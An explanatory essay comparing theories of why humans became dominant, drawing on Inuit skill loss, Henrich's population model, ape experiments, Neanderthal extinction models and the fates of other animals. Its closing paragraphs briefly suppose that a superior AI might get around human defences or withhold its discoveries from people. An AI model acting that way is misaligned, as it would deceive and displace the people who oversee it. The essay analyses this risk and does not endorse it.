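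To catch a seal, a hunter looked for a breathing hole that seals kept open in the ice. He smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. Then he covered most of the hole with snow, set a bit of down over the gap and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he drove in a harpoon with a detachable head tied to a line, and held on until the seal tired. The skills depended on one another, since nobody could stand still for hours at −30 °C without very good clothes, and the lamps burned seal fat.

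Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had about two years to work out how to survive in the Arctic, but they failed. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He asked the Netsilik for help, and they showed him how to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive a dog team. His party survived both winters and then made the first complete voyage through the Northwest Passage.

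The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had 129 men to feed and Amundsen's party numbered seven, in country where the Inuit lived in small groups. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years afterward, the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the many fish in the local streams. They remembered these tools but could not recreate them. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population grew.

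The Polar Inuit knew their habitat well and badly needed the tools, but they could not reinvent them in nearly two generations. This is hard to explain if people adapt to a place through individual ingenuity.

### Practices that work for reasons nobody knows

Bitter manioc, a starchy root that many people in the tropics rely on, contains cyanide. People make it edible by leaching it for a long time to wash out the poison and by toasting it. But *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that even small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over the long term, and that people cannot taste amounts that small.

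Suppose a cook wonders whether all this work is necessary and skips part of it one day. The food tastes fine, and nobody falls ill that week. She could reasonably conclude that the step is unnecessary, but if she keeps skipping it, she will slowly poison her family. By the time anyone is ill, she will have little reason to blame a step she dropped long before. A cook who does what her mother did, without asking why, stays healthy.

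A chemist could measure the cyanide, but chemistry is also the product of many people's accumulated work. The example shows that a person who reasons well from her own experience can end up abandoning a practice that protects her. It also leaves unexplained how people developed the procedure if no one could see its benefit.

Boyd and colleagues argue that people tend to copy whoever is doing well. A boy who notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own may copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited. Even if only the plaiting matters, he gets the better bow, and useful features spread without anyone having identified them. Something similar seems to happen in Fiji, where women avoid certain sea animals while pregnant or breastfeeding. Many of these animals contain toxins, and the taboos reduce poisoning. The women share the same taboos and tend to learn them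 from prestigious women, but they give quite different explanations for them.

Experiments with children fit this picture. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. The chimpanzees open the box more efficiently, but the children's habit is the one that would preserve a manioc recipe. People who copy without understanding will also pick up useless or harmful customs.

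Supporters of the cognitive niche hypothesis have always agreed that people learn from each other. They treat this mainly as a way to save effort, since one person makes a discovery and everyone else can copy it. Boyd and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole benefit. If copying only saves effort, copiers do well and become more common. They then increasingly copy other copiers, whose knowledge may come from a place or time where conditions were different. Copying spreads until the harm from outdated knowledge cancels the benefit of the saved effort. At that point the average person does no better than in a population where nobody copies.

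According to this argument, culture helps a population only if it also produces better knowledge. It can do this if people judge for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't, if they copy the most successful people, or if each generation starts from the improvements of the last.

The invention of the kayak keel combined these processes with reasoning. Hunters in West Greenland could not use guns from their kayaks because the boats veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, imitating the rudders on European ships. It worked badly, but younger hunters copied it. Their versions were poor, so they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and the hidden plates turned out to steady the boat. Others refined the design over the next 50 years. The decisive step was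 an accident, but it happened only because Reimer was trying to solve a problem he had noticed.

### Comparing children with apes

Young children should beat other apes by similar margins at every kind of problem if humans are simply more intelligent, but should pull ahead first on social problems if humans are specialised for learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from an Indonesian care centre. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school.

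Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. For example, participants had to follow a reward as the experimenter moved it, or choose a tool that would work. The social tasks involved learning by watching, communicating, and understanding what someone was looking at or trying to do.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
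|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling which tools would work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Understanding what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on physical problems, but the children scored about twice as high on social ones. The widest gap was in learning by watching. Comparisons between species within each row are more reliable than comparisons between physical and social scores, because participants could get many of the physical tasks right by guessing.

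Although children and chimpanzees tied on physical problems overall, children did better on all three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, and chimpanzees did much better at using a stick. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's intentions as one example. That would fit the cognitive niche theory rather well. Humans ran all the tests, which may have favoured the children, although the researchers point out that the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects.

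Adult humans reason better than chimpanzees, and the study doesn't show otherwise. Herrmann and colleagues think that early social skills let children absorb what their culture knows, and that this produces much of the adult advantage in physical reasoning too. The scores fit this explanation, but the study looked at only one age, so it can't rule out that children's physical reasoning would have pulled ahead later anyway.

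### How population size could limit skill

If knowledge survives by copying, the number of people available to copy it should matter. Henrich (2004) modeled this idea in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Copying is imperfect, so the most common result falls short of that person's skill by α. Results also vary between learners through luck, error or experiment, and β measures the spread. A few learners end up better than the person they copied.

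Two quantities then determine whether average skill rises or falls. The best of N people is, on average, β × ln N more skilled than the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. A learner who copies the best person falls short of her, on average, by α − 0.577β. (The 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses, whose average lies slightly above its peak.) Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

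change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A larger population helps because it is more likely to contain someone exceptional. Variation among learners helps for the same reason, so mistakes are partly useful. Skill holds steady when the two parts of the equation cancel, at N = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is 5 times β, about 83 learners are enough. If a skill is harder to copy and α is 8 times β, about 1,670 are needed. Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the number needed by about 2.7.

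If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the easier skill keeps improving, but more slowly. The harder skill goes from gaining 0.87β per generation to losing about 0.5β. People would gradually get worse at it until they replaced it with something simpler, even though they were no less intelligent than their ancestors. Skilled individuals might occasionally reinvent the lost technique, but it would fade again because too few people could copy it well.

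These figures are illustrations. Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, and he hoped that experimenters would supply them.

### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich built the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People had walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn canoes.

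Some of the difference seems to be due to Tasmanians losing skills they once had. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one 4,000 years ago, and then the bone tools disappeared. Fish bones also vanished from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago. Henrich estimates that an island of 4,000 people had only 800 to 1,000 learners for any given skill, after leaving out children, the old and whichever sex did not practise it. He assumes in his model that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so he attributes the simple toolkit to isolation.

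Climate doesn't seem to explain why the Tasmanians had such simple tools. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate and had bows, several kinds of barbed spear, seal nets and sewn clothing. They also had a larger population than the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with groups to the north. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians tied with the Tiwi for the simplest food-getting tools. The Tiwi were about 5,500 people who lived on two tropical islands and had little contact with the Australian mainland.

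Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They point out that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one takes little skill. The maker breaks a long bone and rubs the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. If isolation had eroded the most difficult skills first, these should have disappeared before the bone points did. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, though Henrich calls them crude rafts. The fish bones are doubtful evidence too, since one archaeologist has suggested that they came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

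Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size made no difference if everyone copied a parent or the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already covered learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person only some of the time, skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to maintain it stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if people never copy the skilled, and there is good evidence that they do. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn first from their parents and later from great hunters.

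The reply seems right, but the model still assumes that a learner can find the best person in the whole population. Someone who knows fifty people gets no direct benefit from a brilliant toolmaker on the far side of the island, so the model probably exaggerates how much population size matters.

Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, and only two supported an effect of population size. One of the supportive studies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that among 40 farming and herding societies, larger ones had more varied and complex tools. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk that food will run out predicts the complexity of toolkits better than population size does, according to surveys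 that *Expanding the causal menu* reviews.

Henrich and colleagues say that these studies counted the wrong thing. The model depends on how many people share information, and a census of one language group misses everyone its members learn from outside it. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, describe hunter-gatherers as moving often between camps and living with many people who are not relatives, which would make the pool of learners much larger than a camp. This is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test until researchers measure contact between groups directly. In laboratory experiments, larger or better-connected groups accumulate more skill, which supports the mechanism. The Tasmanian bone points are poor evidence for it, and the Polar Inuit are a better example of a small group losing knowledge.

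### Bees, chimpanzees and open-ended culture

Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that no other animal had convincingly shown cumulative culture, and that human social learning differed sharply from that of even our closest relatives. Two experiments published on 6 March 2024 made that difference look less sharp.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open, with a reward only after the second. Bees left with the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. Yet about a third of the untrained bees that watched a demonstrator learned to open the box without that extra reward.

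van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, ran a similar test in two groups with 66 chimpanzees in total. For three months the animals had everything they needed to operate a puzzle box, and none of them managed it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others picked up the skill.

In both experiments, animals learned from others something they had failed to discover themselves, which many researchers had thought only humans could do. But people supplied the invention in each case, and no later animal improved on it, so the experiments show only one ingredient of cumulative culture in other species, not the whole process. Apes also have limits on what they will copy. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports on four chimpanzees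 that did not acquire the skill under any of six kinds of demonstration, though four animals are too few to settle what the species can do.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, go further and argue that animal cultures do accumulate changes. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives some of their examples. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony, and queens have done this for so many millions of years that the farmed fungus now differs genetically from the wild kind. It is a stretch to count the fungus as culture, but ants do inherit it, and it has changed a great deal.

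If accumulation is not unique to humans, it can't by itself explain why humans are dominant. Morgan and Feldman think the difference is that human culture is open-ended, meaning it can keep producing new kinds of improvement without reaching a limit. They compared it with animal cultures, with inherited changes in how genes operate that leave the DNA sequence unchanged, and with the effects of parents' own condition on their offspring. All three can accumulate changes for a while and then stop.

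Morgan traces the difference to the way people plan. To make his children's breakfast, he says, he has to get out the pots, measure and add the ingredients, cook them and serve them, and each of these goals contains smaller steps that he has to do in the right order. People can nest goals inside goals almost without limit. An animal that cannot easily imagine a long sequence, or a goal that is useful only as a means to another, will run out of new behaviours to pass on. The bumblebee results fit this explanation, since the bees failed at the step that had no reward of its own.

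Open-endedness is hard to prove because nobody can observe that a process will never stop. Human culture has not stopped developing so far, but the stone tools of early hominins changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years at a time, so the ability to sustain open-ended culture may be recent in our lineage. The proposed link with nested goals is still a hypothesis. If it is correct, human culture is special partly because of a feature of individual minds, which lends some support to the cognitive niche argument.

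### Where the two theories differ

Both sides think people needed both reasoning and culture. Pinker's version of the cognitive niche includes language and shared know-how, and Boyd and colleagues say that culture needs sophisticated thinking. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, from July 2026, suggests why the two might go together. In its models, learning from others takes hold only when individuals are moderately capable. If they know too little, there is nothing reliable to copy, and if each can find out enough alone, copying has little benefit. Humans seem to be an exception to the upper limit, possibly because they keep changing their own surroundings.

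The disagreement is over what limits human success. If the limit is reasoning, at least some people in each society should understand why their tools and recipes work, and a group that loses a useful tool should be able to reinvent it. If the limit is the stock of shared knowledge, people will often use things that nobody understands, and small or isolated groups will lose skills they need. The Polar Inuit and the Fijian taboos favour the cultural niche explanation on these points. But the Yanomamö armadillo hunt, in which a man improvised a probe from a knotted vine, shows that people also solve new problems on the spot.

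The cultural niche also explains the timing of human dominance better. Humans had modern-sized brains long before they became dominant, which is puzzling if brains were the limit but not if knowledge had to build up first. However, it doesn't explain why farming began when it did, and most of its evidence concerns how people survive in difficult places rather than how they control them. People moved from survival to dominance through later accumulated knowledge, such as agriculture and firearms, which no individual invented from nothing either.

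On balance, the evidence suggests that reasoning made cumulative culture possible and that cumulative culture accounts for most of human dominance. An isolated person with no cultural inheritance would still be intelligent but would have a poor chance of surviving, let alone of controlling other species.

The theories were proposed to explain people, but they have different implications for machines. If the cognitive niche theory is right, a single machine that reasoned far better than any human might find ways around human defences, much as hunters get around the defences of prey. If the cultural niche theory is right, the same machine working alone would be in Franklin's position, lacking a great deal of practical knowledge that it could not deduce and would have to learn by slow trial and error.

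But a machine that could learn from human records would be more like Amundsen, who didn't have to rediscover what the Netsilik were willing to teach him. It would still miss skills that people have never written down. A population of machines that shared what they learned would be closer to what made humans dominant. In Henrich's model, learners that copied perfectly would have an α of zero and would never lose a skill, however few there were. If they were also identical, β would be zero too, and they would never gain a skill by copying. Fast accumulation would need many machines that copied accurately but still tried different things.

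The comparison with other animals is also imperfect because people could learn from machines, whereas chimpanzees can't read our books and use what humans have learned to keep up. People would fall behind in knowledge only if the machines withheld their discoveries or made them faster than people could follow.

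## What human dominance did to other humans and other animals

The fate of the Neanderthals is the closest precedent for one highly intelligent population displacing another. They had brains as large as ours, made sophisticated tools and lived in Europe and western Asia for about 400,000 years, but disappeared within several thousand years of meeting modern humans. Among other animals, mammoths died out, cattle multiplied under human control, rats thrive although people try to kill them, and mountain gorillas survive largely because people guard them.

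### The disappearance of the Neanderthals

Modern humans spread from Africa into Eurasia between about 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals were gone by about 40,000 years ago, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers think small groups survived longer in the south. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes groups in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago, but *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) notes doubts about some of the youngest dates from the region.

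*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel et al., 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the last Neanderthals, using DNA from 27 individuals at ten sites in Belgium and France. Modern humans had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago, so the two populations overlapped there for roughly 7,000 years. But radiocarbon dates of bone tools suggest that they may never have lived in Belgium at the same time.

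Modern humans and Neanderthals had children together. Shao and colleagues cite two estimates for the main period of interbreeding, 50,500 to 43,500 years ago and 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. People whose ancestry lies outside sub-Saharan Africa now get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and individuals range from 1 to 4 percent. The share may have started at 6 to 10 percent and fallen within 10 to 20 generations as natural selection removed harmful Neanderthal variants.

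Billions of people carry about two percent Neanderthal DNA. Together, they carry the equivalent of more than 100 million Neanderthals' DNA, while estimates of the number of Neanderthals alive at one time run from 5,000 to 70,000. Neanderthal DNA is therefore far more abundant now than it was when Neanderthals were alive, but the Neanderthals lost all control over the places where they had lived.

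Researchers have found signs of recent interbreeding in the genomes of early modern humans but not in those of late Neanderthals. All 13 sequenced modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for recent modern human ancestry in late Neanderthals. A recent modern human ancestor would have left long unbroken stretches of DNA, since each generation breaks inherited stretches into shorter pieces. The longest candidate stretch was less than half the length they expected, and none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with suitable data shows recent modern human ancestry.

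One possible reason is that the children of mixed couples mostly grew up in modern human groups. Another is that the interbreeding happened early and in a small part of the Neanderthal range, and that all later Eurasians descended from the mixed population. Either way, the finding fits poorly with *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, which proposes that small groups of modern humans kept joining Neanderthal populations and gradually replaced their genes over 10,000 to 30,000 years. If that had happened widely, some of the last Neanderthals should have had modern human ancestors.

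Neanderthals had already survived one crisis before modern humans arrived in numbers. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, studied mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited only from the mother. Twenty of 22 late Neanderthals belonged to a single maternal line that began to branch about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. The population seems to have shrunk into a refuge during a very cold period and then spread across Europe again. A second decline started about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago, and the population did not recover.

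Modern humans were in Europe during the second decline but not the first, which is a reason to suspect them. But the climate was unstable both times. In simulations by Shao and colleagues, the Neanderthals of Iberia were already declining and confined mostly to the coasts when modern humans reached northern Spain about 42,000 years ago.

### Competitive exclusion

Modern humans could have displaced Neanderthals without fighting them. Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when two populations depend on largely the same resources and one of them disappears. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* states the strict form of this principle, that complete competitors cannot coexist over the long term.

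The standard mathematical model of competition goes back to Vito Volterra in 1926 and Alfred Lotka in 1932, and *Species competition* (2008) describes it as simple but powerful. Suppose that population 1 consists of newcomers and population 2 of residents. The model has one equation for each:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + c₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + c₂₁N₁) / K₂)

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of newcomers and residents, and t is time.
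- dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates that each population would have if it were small and had no competitors.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, meaning the number of each that the area could support if the other were absent.
- c₁₂ and c₂₁ are the competition coefficients. c₂₁ is the effect of one newcomer on the residents' growth, compared with the effect of one more resident, and c₁₂ is the same for the effect of a resident on the newcomers.

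A coefficient of 0 means the two populations don't compete, and a coefficient of 1 means a rival takes as much of what a population needs as one of its own members does.

Suppose the area can support 1,200 newcomers or 1,000 residents, perhaps because the newcomers have better tools, and both coefficients are 0.9. Once there are 1,200 newcomers, they compete with the residents as strongly as 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080 extra residents would. That is more than the 1,000 residents the area can support, so the residents decline, however few are left, until they disappear. A handful of newcomers is enough to start this process, because even 1,000 residents use only as much as 900 newcomers would, which leaves room for the newcomers to increase.

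With coefficients of 0.7, the 1,200 newcomers compete like 840 residents. That leaves room for some residents, and both populations persist. Their numbers stop changing when N₁ + 0.7N₂ = 1,200 and N₂ + 0.7N₁ = 1,000, which gives about 980 newcomers and 314 residents.

The newcomers have the same advantage in both cases, so the overlap in needs determines whether the residents survive. They survive if the coefficient is below 1,000/1,200, or about 0.83. To exclude the residents, newcomers need a carrying capacity 11 percent higher than theirs when the coefficients are 0.9, 43 percent higher when they are 0.7, and more than twice as high when they are below 0.5.

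Exclusion can also be very slow. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, calculated from data on recent hunter-gatherers that a population with no limits on its growth would increase by about 0.8 percent a year. With that growth rate, the last residents in the example with coefficients of 0.9 would take about 1,100 years to halve in number. They would decline by less than 2 percent in a generation, so probably nobody alive at the time would notice.

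Neanderthals and modern humans seem to have had very similar needs. Fabre, Condemi and colleagues (2011), in *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans*, analysed 599 isotope measurements, which give chemical evidence of diet, and concluded that the two groups shared dietary habits. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that the two groups used similar habitats. But nobody can measure the competition coefficients of extinct people, so the model shows how exclusion could have worked without proving that it did.

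### Better culture or bad luck

The equations treat carrying capacity as fixed, but people can raise it by inventing better ways to get food. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) lets each population's carrying capacity rise with its level of culture. The level of culture also depends on population size, as in Henrich's model, so growth in either could increase the other.

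In this model, a small group of modern humans with more advanced culture could drive out a larger Neanderthal population that was just as intelligent. This was more likely if population sizes changed faster than culture, presumably because the Neanderthals then had less time to catch up. It was also more likely if a gap in culture made the competition more one-sided. In Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016), Marcus Feldman said that modern humans didn't necessarily need a genetic change in the brain to prevail. He also assumed there was a lot of violence, since a hand axe can be a weapon.

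*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, 2026) uses a later model of this kind in which the two species have identical abilities. In the main example, an area supports 20 individuals of either species if few of them are skilled, and 50 if enough of them are. Where both species have little culture, they coexist at about 13 each. The competition coefficient is 0.5, so where modern humans have reached 50, they compete with Neanderthals as much as 25 more Neanderthals would. The area can support only 20 Neanderthals, so the Neanderthals die out. Modern humans win only because they start with the larger, more skilled population.

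The model produces two waves of expansion. Modern humans first spread thinly among the Neanderthals, then a dense, more skilled population follows and replaces both groups. That would explain why Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for so long and why the Neanderthals then disappeared completely. But the models assume that modern humans had the more advanced culture, and Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable minority of archaeologists dispute this.

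Vaesen and colleagues asked whether Neanderthals could have died out without any competition. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals over 10,000 years, with birth and death rates based on modern humans. They tested three dangers that conservation biologists worry about in small populations. The first is inbreeding, which brings out harmful genes. The second is chance, because a random run of deaths, or of births of one sex, can wipe out a small group. The third, called an Allee effect, is that individuals in a sparse population have trouble finding mates or enough help with hunting and childcare, so they have fewer young.

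Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50. Allee effects were much more serious. Vaesen and colleagues set the share of women giving birth each year at 0.33 × N/(N + A), where N is population size and A is the strength of the effect. With A at zero, a woman has a child every three years. For a population of 1,000, an A of 301 lowered the share to about 0.25, or a child every four years, and all ten simulations ended in extinction. Four years is an ordinary gap between births for recent hunter-gatherers, whose gaps range from 2.3 to 5.4 years.

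Another model gave a similar result. *Living on the edge* (2019) found that a fall of less than 1.5 percent in the survival of the youngest children could have driven the Neanderthals extinct within 2,000 years.

These results show how little it would have taken for Neanderthals to die out, but bad luck does not easily explain the timing. Neanderthals had been few in number for most of their history. If a small population had faced a steady risk of dying out over 400,000 years, the chance that it would do so in the 7,000 years after modern humans arrived would be under 2 percent. Vaesen and colleagues accept that modern humans may have hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another, which would have made all these dangers worse.

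The new genomes count against one part of this account, slow genetic decline. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign of recent inbreeding in a Belgian Neanderthal from about 45,000 years ago, and harmful mutations did not build up over time. Neanderthals in the region seem to have lived in larger or better-connected groups than those in Siberia. These findings don't rule out that scattered groups had too few children at the very end.

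Competition and the Neanderthals' small numbers probably worked together, since competition for food is one of the things that could reduce child survival by a percent or two. If so, modern humans did not have to be more intelligent to replace the Neanderthals, because having more people and better accumulated know-how would have been enough. That weakens the argument from human history that intelligence in particular brings control, but it also means that a group can be replaced by a rival that is no more intelligent.

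### The loss of the largest animals

Almost 180 species of land vertebrates weighing at least 45 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Destructive by nature?* (Cardini, 2025) reviews these extinctions, which hit every continent except Antarctica. Mammoths, giant sloths and Australia's *Diprotodon*, the largest known marsupial, all disappeared. Europe lost all its land animals of more than a ton, and species there vanished at least ten times as fast as in the previous 700,000 years. Losses were even worse in the Americas and Australasia, and mildest in Africa.

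Scientists still disagree about what caused the extinctions, which happened while modern humans were spreading around the world but also while the climate was changing quickly. Cardini cites two recent statistical studies, one by Stewart and colleagues, who blame the climate, and one by Lemoine and colleagues, who blame humans. Archaeologists have found few sites where people clearly killed these animals, and it is often hard to date people's arrival precisely enough to compare it with a particular extinction.

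The best argument for human involvement is that most of these animals had survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods. The extinct species were also on average 100 to 1,000 times heavier than the survivors, a stronger bias towards size than in any other extinction of the last 66 million years. That fits human involvement, because large animals offer hunters the most meat and breed the most slowly. Humans and climate could also have acted together, with hunting wiping out populations that a changing climate had already reduced. It seems likely that many of these species would have survived without people, although the evidence isn't conclusive for any one species.

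Slow breeding helps explain how hunters could have done this when the world's entire human population was perhaps half that of present-day London. Suppose a herd of 1,000 animals can grow by at most 3 percent a year, and hunters kill 50 a year, or about one a week. The herd gains 30 animals in the first year and fewer each year after that, because fewer are left to breed. It is gone in about 31 years. A real hunting band might move on as game became scarce, but it might also live mostly on other food and still kill the rare species whenever it met one.

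Some animals gained by accident from human hunting. Bison spread across North America after competitors such as mammoths and horses had gone extinct. Probably at least 30 million bison lived there before 1800, but commercial hunting and the clearing of the plains for cattle left only about a thousand by the end of the nineteenth century. Several hundred thousand are alive today, most of them livestock on ranches. Bison themselves changed little during these swings, which followed changes in what people wanted from them and their land.

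### Animals that people find useful

The chicken is the world's most successful bird by numbers alone. More than 25 billion are alive at any time, about three for every person, because people raise them for meat and eggs. Cattle have also multiplied since people domesticated them about 11,000 years ago.

The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, needed the same grass and water as farmers' herds, and people also hunted it. Domestic cattle multiplied while the aurochs declined, and the last aurochs died in Poland in 1627. In terms of the competition model, the two populations had almost identical needs, and people kept adding to the domestic one.

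The size of an animal population doesn't show how well the animals live. Farmers usually slaughter chickens raised for meat at six or seven weeks old, although chickens can live for years. People decide when the chickens eat, how fast they grow and whether they ever go outdoors. Domestication shows that both sides of an arrangement can grow in number while one side has no control. This is relevant to forecasts by some writers on AI that people and machines will benefit each other.

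Usefulness also protects animals only while it lasts. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors and cars took over their work because they did it more cheaply, and farmers stopped breeding replacements.

### Animals that people cannot get rid of

Rats and city pigeons are commensal species, which live alongside people and feed on what people store or throw away. A 2014 statistical estimate put New York's rat population at about 2 million, and very rough estimates of the world's feral pigeon population reach several hundred million. Nobody planned for these animals, and cities spend a lot of money trying to reduce their numbers.

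Rats survive partly because they compete very little with people. They need no land of their own, and most of what they eat in cities is waste. They also breed fast. A female can have her first litter at around three months old and several litters a year after that, so a city that kills half its rats may have as many as before within months.

Rats still depend on people failing to get rid of them. A poisoned-bait campaign killed every rat on South Georgia, a remote island that new rats couldn't easily reach, and the island's managers declared it free of rats in 2018. Cities could probably have far fewer rats if they sealed their rubbish and buildings, but most aren't willing to pay what that would cost.

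Abundance alone gives a species little protection. The passenger pigeon of North America numbered in the billions in the early 19th century, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Unlike city pigeons, passenger pigeons laid a single egg at a time and nested in enormous colonies that hunters could easily find. Once the colonies broke up, the remaining birds may have been too scattered to breed well, another example of the Allee effect.

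### Animals that people decide to protect

Gorillas are not useful to people as cattle are, and they breed too slowly to survive the way rats do. A female usually has one infant about every four years. Gorillas also live in forests that people can cut down for timber and farmland. The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses gorillas' dependence on humans to illustrate what superintelligent machines might mean for people.

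Western lowland gorillas, which live in central Africa, number more than 300,000, but hunting, Ebola and forest loss have been reducing them. Mountain gorillas are much rarer but are increasing. Their population in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, grew from only about 250 in the early 1980s to just over 600 by 2016. Including a second population in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest, the total had reached 1,063 by 2018.

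Mountain gorillas have recovered because people made an unusual effort to protect them. Rangers patrol the parks and remove snares, vets treat injured gorillas in the forest, and tourists pay large sums to see them, which gives governments and local people a reason to keep the forest standing. Even so, all the world's mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest that total roughly 800 square kilometres, with farms up to the edges. They cannot enlarge the parks or keep the money coming. If people lost interest, the gorillas would be no more able to protect themselves than they were in 1980.

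Concern of this kind came late. Waring and colleagues date nature reserves to the industrial period and policies against extinction to later still, long after people began hunting together. They argue that societies tend to develop ways of exploiting a resource before they develop ways of protecting it, which they do once the damage is visible. Whaling ships, for example, came long before treaties that limited whaling. Protection can easily come too late for a species that breeds slowly. Mammoths might have had enough public support to be saved, but there were no conservation programmes 10,000 years ago.

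Cardini takes some encouragement from how quickly culture can change. He argues that human destructiveness is not fixed in our genes, and that the abilities that let people transform ecosystems could also help restore them. The recovery of the mountain gorillas supports his argument on a small scale. But the fate of most wild species still depends more on whether they interfere with what people want than on whether anyone cares about them.

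### What carries over to a dominant party that people design

The largest difference between the historical record and the case of AI is that people choose how to build and train AI systems, and can test them and refuse to use the ones that behave badly. Mammoths and Neanderthals had no such influence over how modern humans evolved. If people can make machines that reliably care about human interests, what happened to other species is weak evidence of what would happen to us. The record contains no example of a species that designed its successor, so it cannot be used to judge whether making such machines is feasible.

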